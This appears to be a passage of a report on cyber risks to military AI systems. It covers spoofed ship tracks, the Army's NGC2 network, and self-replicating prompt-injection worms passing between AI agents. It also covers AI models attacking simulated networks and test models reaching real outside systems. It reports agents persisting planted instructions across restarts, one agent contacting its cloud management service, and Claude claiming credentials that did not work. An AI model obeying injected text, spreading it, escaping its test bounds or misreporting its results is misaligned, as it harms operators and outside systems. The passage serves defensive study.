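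Some of the false tracks showed ships from NATO and allied countries entering Russian waters. In June 2021 the British destroyer HMS *Defender* was docked in Odesa, in view of a live webcam, while its track showed it sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. A few days later the ship did sail through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. A false track then could have shown the destroyer much closer to shore.

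Several shore stations seemed to have received the false ship positions, so an analyst who only counted stations would have thought the evidence strong. But no satellite had received them, and one receiver in Poland had supposedly picked up a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away. Global Fishing Watch could not establish how the false data got in or who put it there.

### A worked scenario: the wrong freighter

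In a hypothetical scenario, a navy is searching for a freighter that carries smuggled weapons. An adversary wants the navy to attack an innocent freighter whose transmitter has broken down. The adversary creates a false track with the smuggler's identity and the innocent ship's position, and feeds it into a public tracking site. A commercial provider takes data from the site and sells it to the navy.

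The navy's coastal radar has already detected the innocent ship. Radar measures a ship's position and speed, but not its name. The navy's decision-support system merges the radar contact with the commercial track because the two match in position, speed and course, so the contact on the map now has the smuggler's name. A hurried user could easily think the radar has confirmed the ship's identity, when it has confirmed only that a ship is there.

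Suppose that, from radar alone, the system gives a 5% chance that the contact is the smuggler, or odds of 1 to 19. Its designers assume that a feed would show the smuggler's name 90% of the time if the contact were the smuggler, and 1% of the time if it were not. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the contact is the smuggler ÷ chance if it is not).

The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.01, or 90, so the odds rise to 90 to 19 and the probability to about 83%. The navy subscribes to a second commercial feed, which shows the same name. If the system treats this as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 90 again.

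| Evidence | Chance that the contact is the smuggler |
|---|---|
| Radar alone | 5% |
| Radar and one feed | 83% |
| Radar and two feeds, counted as independent | 99.8% |
| Radar and two feeds, counted as one source | 83% |

The second provider, however, buys its data from the same public site. Once the first feed shows the smuggler's name, the second is certain to show it too, whether or not the name is correct. The ratio for the second feed is therefore 1, and the probability should stay at 83%, even with ten more copies.

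Even 83% is too high if an enemy may be interfering. The designers based the 1% error rate on ordinary mistakes, but an enemy can choose which ship the feed misidentifies. If the chance of a false name were 10%, a single feed would raise the probability to only 32%. A confidence score that is accurate in peacetime can therefore be badly wrong in war.

The commander sees a named ship, a position and a score of 99.8%. Unless the display also shows the source of each piece of evidence, the commander cannot tell from it that the identification depends on one website.

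### Where a cross-check would stop it

The provider could catch the false track before selling it by checking whether the station that supposedly received each message was within range. It could also compare shore reports with satellite reports. A satellite would probably have picked up at least some of a real ship's messages, so a track that appears only in shore reports is suspicious. This is not proof that the track is false, because satellites miss some broadcasts in crowded waters. The comparison would not expose a crew that falsified its own broadcasts or a ship with a spoofed receiver, because in both cases a real ship is transmitting.

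The navy has another chance to detect the deception when it merges the data. Radar may have followed the contact since it left port, while the smuggler's track began somewhere else, or the two ships may differ in size. In either case, the system should keep the contact and the name separate and warn the operator. *SpoofTrackBench* (2025), which proposes a way to test drone-tracking software against spoofing, uses a similar check. The software displays a warning if radar suggests spoofing and an aircraft's own broadcast does not support the track. Extra data feeds therefore make a system harder to deceive, provided they come from different sensors.

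Different sensors can share a weakness. A ship's radar measures the position of other vessels relative to the ship, and the software typically uses the ship's own GPS position to place them on a map. If one spoofing signal shifted every GPS receiver in the area by the same amount, the radar contacts would still match the positions that other vessels broadcast, but all of them would appear in the wrong place on the map.

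The most reliable check in the scenario is to look at the freighter with a drone's camera or from a patrol boat before the commander acts. Satellite images are slower. The free radar images that Global Fishing Watch used covered any given place in Europe about every other day, and clouds can block optical images. When the false track of an American destroyer briefly entered Russian waters in November 2020, no image was available to check it against.

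Checking every anomaly by eye would be impractical. Raymaker and colleagues found an average of roughly 250 episodes a day worldwide, and their method counted only the obvious ones. A navy would have to reserve close inspection for cases where a decision depends on the answer, and some decisions leave little time for it, especially those based on warning data for nuclear forces. An adversary could also flood a feed with false tracks until analysts stopped trusting it and could no longer use the real ones.

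If no one checks beforehand, the mistake may go unnoticed for a long time. In the opinion article *For ethical artificial intelligence, security is pivotal* (2020), Jan Kallberg of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point argues that in a large war where ground forces cannot inspect what was hit, operators might not learn for weeks, or until after the war, that an AI-supported decision was wrong. A navy that boarded the innocent freighter would learn of its error within minutes, but one that sank it with a missile from a hundred kilometres away might record that it had destroyed the smuggler.

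## Military AI systems connected to each other

In the freighter scenario, false data caused an error in one navy's decision-support system. Armed forces also connect such systems to weapons, supply programs and one another, so an error in one can spread to many more. Systems further along the chain are often less able to detect the error because they receive a conclusion, such as "enemy tank at this position", without the image or radar signal behind it.

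### One data layer for many applications

The US Army is building a network of this kind, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) describes its four layers: transport, infrastructure, data and applications. NGC2 combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, for tasks ranging from planning to drone operations, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The applications are organised around Lattice, a software platform from the American company Anduril.

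A common data layer makes it easier to add equipment. Engineers would have to maintain up to 780 connections if 40 applications all exchanged data directly with one another, but only 40 if each connected to a common layer. According to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026), Anduril says the Army can then add a sensor, application or weapon without rebuilding the underlying architecture.

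Army leaders also want AI in command to enable human decisions "at machine speed", according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. During an exercise in Colorado in 2025, soldiers fired 26 live howitzer missions with the new software. Anduril said they fired in seconds, while crews beside them using older methods struggled with delays.

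Those 40 connections still link every application indirectly to every other. Suppose an intruder compromises a vehicle-tracking application and relabels a friendly vehicle as an enemy. The data layer passes the record to the commander's map, the planning software and the program that matches weapons to targets. The record is in the right format and comes from an approved application, so they may well accept it. The damage depends on each application's permissions. If the tracking application may change a vehicle's position but not its identity, the data layer can reject the false label.

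Systems can also lose information about uncertainty when they pass data to each other. An image-recognition program might assign a 70% probability to an object being a tank, and the next program might store only the word "tank". A planner further along would then treat the identification as certain. An attacker would only have to push the first program's score above its threshold for reporting a tank.

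The Army is now expanding the network. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, and Palantir, which also makes Maven, remains a partner (the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026)). An October contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years starts with I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific. Anduril expects these units to coordinate with allies while their communications are disrupted and intermittent. Under those conditions, some units might receive a false report, lose their connection, and not get the correction until hours later.

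About 10,000 soldiers tested NGC2 in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Some temporarily lost access to parts of the system, and some kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. The whiteboards would also have been useful if an intruder had altered the digital map.

### The GC REAIM ratings

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched in 2023, rates 12 military activities on "systems-of-systems" risk in *Responsible by Design* (2025). A high rating means an activity is so embedded in others that a problem can have complex, cascading effects, while a low rating means the activity happens largely in isolation.

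| Rating | Activities |
|---|---|
| High | Command, control and communications; intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; platforms and weapons; cyber and information |
| Moderate | Policy; research and testing; training; logistics; human augmentation |
| Low | Human and legal resources; acquisition and procurement; health and medicine |

These ratings are the judgement of GC REAIM's commissioners, based on contributions gathered at its meetings and while drafting rather than on a count of failures. The reasoning is plausible, though. Intelligence data feeds command systems, and command affects every other operation, so an error in either could spread widely.

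The ratings are a poor guide to where an intruder would start. The commission also judged how closely each activity resembles its civilian equivalent, and the five closest (policy, human and legal resources, procurement, logistics and medicine) all have a moderate or low systems-of-systems rating. These are also the activities in which an armed force can most easily use ordinary commercial software. An intruder might therefore start in an activity with a moderate rating and affect one with a high rating, as in the earlier example of the supply office. GC REAIM partly allows for this by treating logistics as a contributor to risk in operations.

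### The Army's memo on its prototype

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, signed an internal memo about its security. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*).

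Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, so an intruder who stole one soldier's login would hardly have needed to break into other accounts or machines. The system also kept no log of what users did, so investigators would have struggled to tell what the intruder had read or changed.

The third problem was that the prototype hosted other companies' software without an Army security assessment. One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Many flaws found in a code review turn out to be harmless or impossible to reach, but nobody had yet established which of these were.

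Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of how likely an adversary was to gain "persistent undetectable access". According to *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025), the memo also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". Anduril had boasted of having a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

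Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said the company had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Even if that was true, the Army's system could still have been vulnerable, because other companies' applications ran on it. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army find and reduce the risks. Garciga thought that only one application still had vulnerabilities by early October, and that developers had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks.

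The memo is good evidence that the Army connected software before it had basic controls, but it describes an early-stage prototype and is not evidence of a break-in. The quick repairs suggest that the review worked as intended, at least for the flaws it found.

By August 2026 officials were describing a stricter process. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's modernisation of command systems, told Axios that every application now undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. These accounts come from the Army itself, but the measures they describe directly address the memo's complaint about unchecked software.

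Some controls also have to change once soldiers use them. An earlier version of the tablet software made troops repeatedly enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to let soldiers log in once, with further controls in the background. A single login is probably safer than a password that soldiers write on the tablet, but the background controls then matter more if an enemy captures a tablet that is already logged in.

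### Autonomous systems that disagree

Connected systems can also fail together without an intruder. In *Lessons in Learning* (2025), Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that groups of autonomous systems have vulnerabilities that may not appear when engineers test each system alone. Existing technical standards mostly cover how machines communicate. Wallin thinks the Pentagon also needs standards for how machines behave together, such as automatically staying out of each other's line of fire.

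Human crews can fall back on training, intuition and conversation when a plan goes wrong. Autonomous systems, even those from different vendors, need their coordination programmed in advance, as CNAS (2025) explains in announcing the study.

Wallin illustrates the problem with a fictional scenario from 2035. A surveillance drone spots what looks like a tank, and a commander sends two attack drones from different manufacturers. One classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank and the other, with equal confidence, as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents the drones from contacting a human, and their batteries are running low. They can still exchange their classifications, but that doesn't settle which one is right.

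Each of the obvious solutions has a drawback. In a hypothetical example, each drone recognises a real enemy tank 90% of the time and mistakes a friendly carrier for a tank 10% of the time, and the drones' errors are independent of each other.

| Rule | Chance of striking a real tank | Chance of striking a friendly carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Strike if either drone sees a tank | 99% | 19% |
| Strike only if both see a tank | 81% | 1% |

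Requiring both drones to agree before a strike prevents most mistaken strikes, but the drones then miss nearly a fifth of real targets. An enemy can also protect a tank from both drones by disguising it well enough to confuse one drone's model. If either drone's identification is enough to trigger a strike, an enemy can cause a strike on a friendly vehicle by making one model misclassify it.

If both drones used the same recognition software, they might make the same mistakes, and the 1% figure could rise towards 10%. Wallin's drones gave conflicting results, which was a warning that one of them was wrong, but two identical drones might have struck the carrier without any such warning.

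Wallin also points out that future plans involve hundreds or thousands of autonomous systems. Without a communications link, operators might not know that a conflict between these systems had put friendly forces at risk.

### How planted text passes between AI agents

AI agents can exchange ordinary language, which gives an attacker more options than the simple classifications that the drones in Wallin's scenario exchange. An agent's model receives its user's instructions, the documents it reads and other agents' messages as one stream of text, and it cannot always distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. A prompt injection that one agent follows can therefore spread to others through the text it writes.

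*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) notes that agents are useful in groups because they send messages, delegate tasks and share context. Agents usually trust these exchanges and do not filter them. In a hypothetical headquarters, one agent might summarise foreign news while another helps to plan operations. If an instruction planted in a news story survives in the summary, the planning agent reads it as part of the other agent's report.

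Agents can spread the text through shared memory without messaging each other directly. If the news agent saves its summary, another agent may retrieve it weeks later, after the original story has disappeared from the web. An infected agent can also spread the attacker's instructions through tools, by recommending a web page or add-on that contains them, which other agents may open or install.

The agents that outsiders can contact often have few permissions. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who wants to influence agents with more authority needs text that spreads to them from these exposed agents. A self-replicating prompt injection does this by telling each agent to carry out the attacker's task and pass the instruction on.

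Structured messages leave less room for this, because a field that accepts only map coordinates cannot hold a sentence. But many designers let agents write freely to one another. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic designs for AI trading systems and found that 10 passed free text between agents with different roles.

### The first laboratory worms

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. In 2024 researchers showed that text could spread between AI agents in a similar way. They named one of their experiments Morris II, after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet within hours in 1988.

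Morris II targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and consult them when writing replies. Researchers tested it in a controlled system with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, an American energy company. An assistant could retrieve a poisoned message, copy its instructions into a new email and add private information from its user's mail. The recipient's assistant had to process the message automatically, but the recipient did not have to open an attachment or click a link.

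In one configuration tested in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about one in five emails from an infected assistant compromised a new assistant. To sustain the spread, each infected assistant would have to cause more than one new infection on average, which at that rate means emailing more than five uninfected assistants. The experiment showed that such a worm was feasible, but it did not show that one was spreading on public email systems.

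*Prompt Infection* (2024) studied groups of AI agents that pass messages to one another. Self-replicating attacks could steal data or disrupt the group, and in most scenarios they outperformed attacks that did not copy themselves. The researchers proposed labelling messages that come from an agent, which considerably reduced infections when combined with other defences. They tested the labelling only against attacks written by hand, and warned that computer-generated ones might get past it.

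Agent Smith, another 2024 experiment, used an image instead of text. The researchers placed one altered image in the memory of a single agent, in a simulated population of up to a million agents that could read text and images. The agents talked in pairs, and the infection spread exponentially to almost all of them. If every agent has one conversation per round, the number infected can at most double each round, so going from one to a million takes at least 20 rounds.

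### An infection that survives a restart

The 2024 experiments mostly used simplified systems. *AgentWorm* tested a worm on an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents that had more than 40,000 active installations. The experiment ran on an isolated network.

An OpenClaw agent reads a set of files at the start of each session, including one with instructions for its behavior. The worm got the agent to write new instructions into that file. The agent then followed them after every restart and passed them to other agents in shared chats. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if it saved the instructions, carried them out after a restart and sent them on during a routine conversation.

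The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five AI models and three routes of infection. The infected agent could share a link to a web page, recommend a malicious add-on or send the instructions directly.

| Model | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
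| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The add-on was the most successful route overall and worked well even on models that resisted the other two. This is relevant to Chiulli's complaint about unchecked third-party software, although the memo was about ordinary flaws in code rather than instructions to an AI agent.

The worm could also try each target up to three times, which raised its success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. In all 90 trials of a separate set, the instructions were still in the agent's file after five restarts.

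Some agents refused to carry out the harmful task but still spread the worm. Agents using Kimi-K2.5 carried out the task in 48% of trials and passed the instructions on in 55%. A defender who looked only for harmful commands would miss the agents that only spread the worm.

The worm weakened as it spread when agents had to repeat its instructions in their own words. Chains that relied on direct messages lasted an average of three hops out of a maximum of five, because each retelling made the instructions vaguer and less authoritative. Chains that used an add-on averaged 4.8 hops because every agent received an identical copy.

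One defence, OpenClaw's optional sandbox, stopped the worm completely. The sandbox isolates an agent so that its actions cannot affect the rest of the computer. However, none of the public deployments the researchers examined had turned on the controls that would break the cycle of infection.

The researchers also projected how the worm might spread through 40,000 agents. They assumed that each infected agent met five others per cycle, of which it would initially infect 2.0 to 4.2, depending on the model. Even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents each cycle, 37% to 58% would remain infected. These figures are much less certain than the laboratory results because they depend on the assumed number of contacts and on every agent having the same weakness.

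Using different software would not necessarily stop such a worm. An adapted version achieved similar infection rates on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes another worm that spreads between different agent programs through the files they store. It also reports that letting an agent read a file can be more dangerous than letting it write one. Ordinary security rules tend to focus on who can change a file, but an agent that reads a poisoned file may then misuse all its other permissions.

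### Ideas that spread by persuasion

Papadopoulos and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether agents could persuade one another to abandon their work. They put six agents on a shared programming project and secretly gave one of them a cause to promote. The causes ranged from whale conservation to the dominance of AI over humans. That agent could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file contained clear advocacy for the cause at the end.

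The harmless causes spread among nearly all the models. The AI-dominance cause spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable models may therefore be harder to infect with harmful ideas, though the models differed in other ways too.

Besides talking, some infected Gemini agents wrote programs to copy the cause into other files or changed settings so that it would reappear. They rarely went further, but in one of 20 trials, an agent tried to contact a service that manages the cloud computer it was running on.

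Far fewer agents became infected when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to spread the cause to the rest. A military network could therefore route all outside text through one agent with few permissions, although that agent would need to be hard to persuade.

In another test, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so the cause could survive only in their files. Some versions lasted ten hops between agents, but the message often changed. A claim that American technology should dominate became a remark about the type of computer the agents were using, and this altered message kept spreading just as well. An attacker could not rely on this kind of spread for a precise military effect, but even a meaningless message could distract agents from their work.

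Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune to them. Agents with no task were more vulnerable than busy ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat real but currently limited, and expect larger groups of agents to put more pressure on these defences. An attacker could also try to develop a message that works despite the warning.

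The contrast with *AgentWorm* probably reflects differences in the instructions as well as in the models that received them. A demand to support AI supremacy is easy to spot. The worm's instructions were written as routine setup steps, which an agent in a military headquarters would have more reason to accept.

How far an infection spreads between AI agents depends on how they are connected as much as on how often its message persuades them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that even a message that rarely succeeds can keep spreading in networks where a few hubs have far more links than the rest. An agent that briefed every unit in a corps would be such a hub.

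### From conventional systems to nuclear decisions

The most serious proposed consequence of corrupted military AI is an accidental nuclear war. States with nuclear weapons are reluctant to use AI in the critical parts of nuclear command. But Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, argues that this may not be enough, because conventional intelligence and surveillance systems also supply information to nuclear commanders. If an adversary corrupted those systems, leaders might wrongly believe an attack was coming or misread the other side's actions.

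Saltini cites no case in which this scenario has happened. For it to happen, an adversary would have to corrupt a conventional system, and the false report would have to reach people who advise on nuclear weapons. Those advisers would have to believe it despite their other sources, and leaders would have to act before anyone found the error.

The early steps are the easiest to support. Outsiders have put false warships into public tracking data, and the Army's own review found that a prototype command network lacked basic controls. But neither case involved nuclear command systems, which armed forces are likely to protect much better.

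The advisers would be less likely to believe the false report if they had other sources independent of the corrupted system. They would probably reject a false report of a launch if unconnected radar and satellites showed no missiles. The danger is greater with less direct evidence, such as signs that the other side is dispersing its launchers, because several intelligence systems might repeat the same false observation, as in the freighter scenario.

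A nuclear state has little reason to convince its rival that an attack is under way, since the rival might respond with a real one. It has a better reason to hide its forces, and Saltini gives the example of altering drone images to disguise a mobile missile launcher. This could still be dangerous if the rival discovered the deception and took it as preparation for an attack. A false alarm could also be an accident, just as air defences near Gaza probably changed where ships appeared on the map without targeting them. And a third country or an armed group might want two rivals to fight.

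Saltini also describes how a cyber-attack could raise the risk of nuclear use without producing a false report. If the attack caused cascading failures across a highly networked force, the country might lose confidence in its conventional defences and, in an extreme case, consider a limited nuclear strike as a last resort. The failure would have to be much larger than any in the documented cases, and leaders would have to believe that their forces could not recover in time. They would be less likely to reach that point if their forces had practised working without the network.

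These conditions make the scenario unlikely in peacetime, but a crisis could make several of them more likely at once. Attackers would be more active, analysts would be readier to believe a warning, and leaders would have less time to check it. Saltini recommends keeping AI out of critical nuclear functions, maintaining human oversight, and having a way to return to manual control if something looks wrong. Keeping AI out of nuclear command would not block a false report from a conventional system, so people who receive such reports would also need to know which sensors they came from.

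## How AI tools change an intruder's movement between networks

Even when a route leads from a civilian system to a military one, an intruder has to find and follow it, which has usually taken skilled people days or months. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, divides an intrusion into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to taking control of it.

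An intruder moving between networks spends most of their effort on four tasks. They must find a flaw, such as a programming mistake or an exposed password, that lets them into an outer system. They must then learn which other machines exist, what each one does and which of them trust the machine they control. They also need credentials that those machines will accept. Each further move takes new work because the next machine may run different software.

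AI can now help with all four. Thapa and colleagues find that it helps attackers carry out reconnaissance, adapt attack code and coordinate multi-stage attacks faster. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that researchers have found AI being used in real intrusions to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of the attack.

AI does less to shorten the time intruders spend waiting. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks before it contacted the intruders, and an intruder who needs an administrator to log in has to wait until one does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals, although in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) it expects them to work faster and on a larger scale.

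### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test covers moving through it more than breaking in.

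AISI reported the first complete attack in April 2026. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for newer models in May, and AISI reported results for a much harder range in December.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average 16 steps) | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (average 22 steps) | None |
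| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy (no set route) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | Automated only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated only |

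A small improvement at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long attack, because every step has to work. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step about 96.3% of the time would complete the attack 30% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to about 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. Defenders can benefit from the same effect. If they made just two of the steps work only half the time, the better model's completion rate would fall from 60% to about 15%.

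Zero Energy tested whether good defences would have this effect. It imitates a company with separate office, management and research networks. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. The models started with a network connection but no account, and had to gain administrator control of the research network.

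The defences stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time, although that model can nearly complete The Last Ones, but they did not stop its successors. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in computing costs, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

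Each computer in the test ran automated protection, but no human defenders watched for alerts or responded to them. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows security features, and the machines lacked the latest updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zorz adds that the range differed from most organisations' networks because it had no real users, no old equipment and no cloud login services. The lack of users and old equipment may have made the attack harder, since both give intruders more weaknesses to exploit.

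The result is therefore strong evidence about movement inside a well-built, unmonitored network. Armed forces do monitor their networks, but the people doing so can miss a lot. If the anonymous accounts are right, the Cloud One intruders went unnoticed for months.

The security company Irregular tested AI models on the earlier task of finding unknown flaws, using real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, "Elite".

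A company can enforce safeguards on its own service but not on an *open-weight* model, whose files anyone can download and alter. On The Last Ones, such models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. One long test run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. If open-weight models stay about seven months behind, attackers could have one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027.

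### Test models that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems on outside networks during cyber tests. The company's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the models' instructions described a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic missed the fourth incident when it first reviewed its records.

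Models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. Most of these cases involved basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An armed force that tests a model on a supposedly isolated network could make the same configuration mistake, and might then unintentionally attack a civilian company.

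### Espionage and crime

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its AI model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve using stolen credentials to move to other systems.

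Security researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing the technical traces that would let others check the account or search for the same intruders. Some also thought Anthropic exaggerated the novelty, since hackers have automated parts of their work for decades. The percentage is hard to interpret because a model can run thousands of routine commands while a person makes the few decisions that matter most. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. Booz Allen, which sells cyber services, describes the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI", a summary that leaves out these qualifications.

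More recently, the NCSC saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents. The attackers mostly combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with security-testing software. AI made them faster and more persistent, but the NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. An intruder may not need AI at all, as experts said of the Cloud One breach.

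### Faster and cheaper intrusions

Speed matters because an intruder has to finish before defenders notice and expel them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders take 24 hours on average to do this and are equally likely to do it at any moment. An intruder who needs t hours then has a probability of e^(−t/24) of finishing first.

| Average time to expel an intruder | Intruder needs 20 hours | Intruder needs 5 hours |
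|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 43% | 81% |
| 2 hours | 0.005% | 8% |

Faster defenders could more than cancel out the intruder's gain. The calculated gain may also be too high, because an intruder who does the same work four times as fast makes four times as many suspicious moves per hour. An automatic alarm might go off at the same stage of the attack as before, but staff would have less time to act on it.

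AI could also raise the chance that an intruder gets from one system to the next. In the worked example, an intruder inside a neighbouring system had a 20% chance of getting into the military one. If AI tripled that chance to 60%, the military system's yearly risk would rise from 10.5% to 27%. With better controls, tripling the chance from 2% to 6% would raise the yearly risk from about 2% to just under 4%. R in the surrounding network would be about 0.6, so intrusions would still tend to die out. Separating systems would therefore still help against a better attacker, as long as the attacker cannot break the controls that keep them separate.

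Cheap AI labour may lead intruders to pursue more victims. The SolarWinds intruders seem to have explored fewer than 1% of the networks they could have entered. They may have wanted to avoid notice, but they also had a limited number of skilled people. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168 per network. At that rate, exploring 1,000 networks would cost $168,000, which is little for a government. A small military supplier that once seemed too unimportant to attack might then be worth the effort.

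### The "tenfold" rise in vulnerabilities

In September 2026 several news reports carried the claim that AI had caused a "tenfold" rise in vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's ageing networks. Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article, attributes the claim to Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads the Pentagon's cyber defence command.

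The figure comes from a talk Stanton gave on 10 September at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington. DefenseScoop's report from that day, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026), gives a narrower version, in which Stanton said that the number of *zero-day* vulnerabilities had multiplied "by a factor of ten". A zero-day is a flaw for which the software's maker has not yet released a fix, often because the maker does not know about it. As DefenseScoop reported it, the remark concerned zero-days in general, not only those in the Pentagon's networks. Neither article gives the actual numbers or the period they cover.

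Such a count includes only flaws that somebody has found, so a tenfold rise could mean that people are searching old software more thoroughly, rather than that the software has become worse. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said at the same summit that AI had revealed long-standing problems rather than created new ones, CyberScoop reports. The danger still grows if attackers find these flaws before defenders fix them.

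Stanton also said that defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but that an attacker with AI can combine several minor ones into a serious attack. This may matter more for connected systems than his previous point. If the Army assessed the hundreds of flaws in its NGC2 prototype one at a time, it could miss a dangerous combination, especially if the flaws were in different applications.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

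AI has also found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects software. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings and told the US government about the weaknesses. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

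An attacker who could break a widely used digital signature method could forge software updates and login tokens without first stealing a key or breaking into a supplier. Every system that used the method would share this weakness, but the companies' assurance implies that their findings do not make such an attack possible now.

### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can search for flaws with the same models. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's cyber policy chief sees 'huge opportunity' with frontier AI models*, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws. Software makers released patches at record rates in the months after June 2026, and Martin notes that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The increase that the NCSC reported in November suggests that the rise may only have been delayed.

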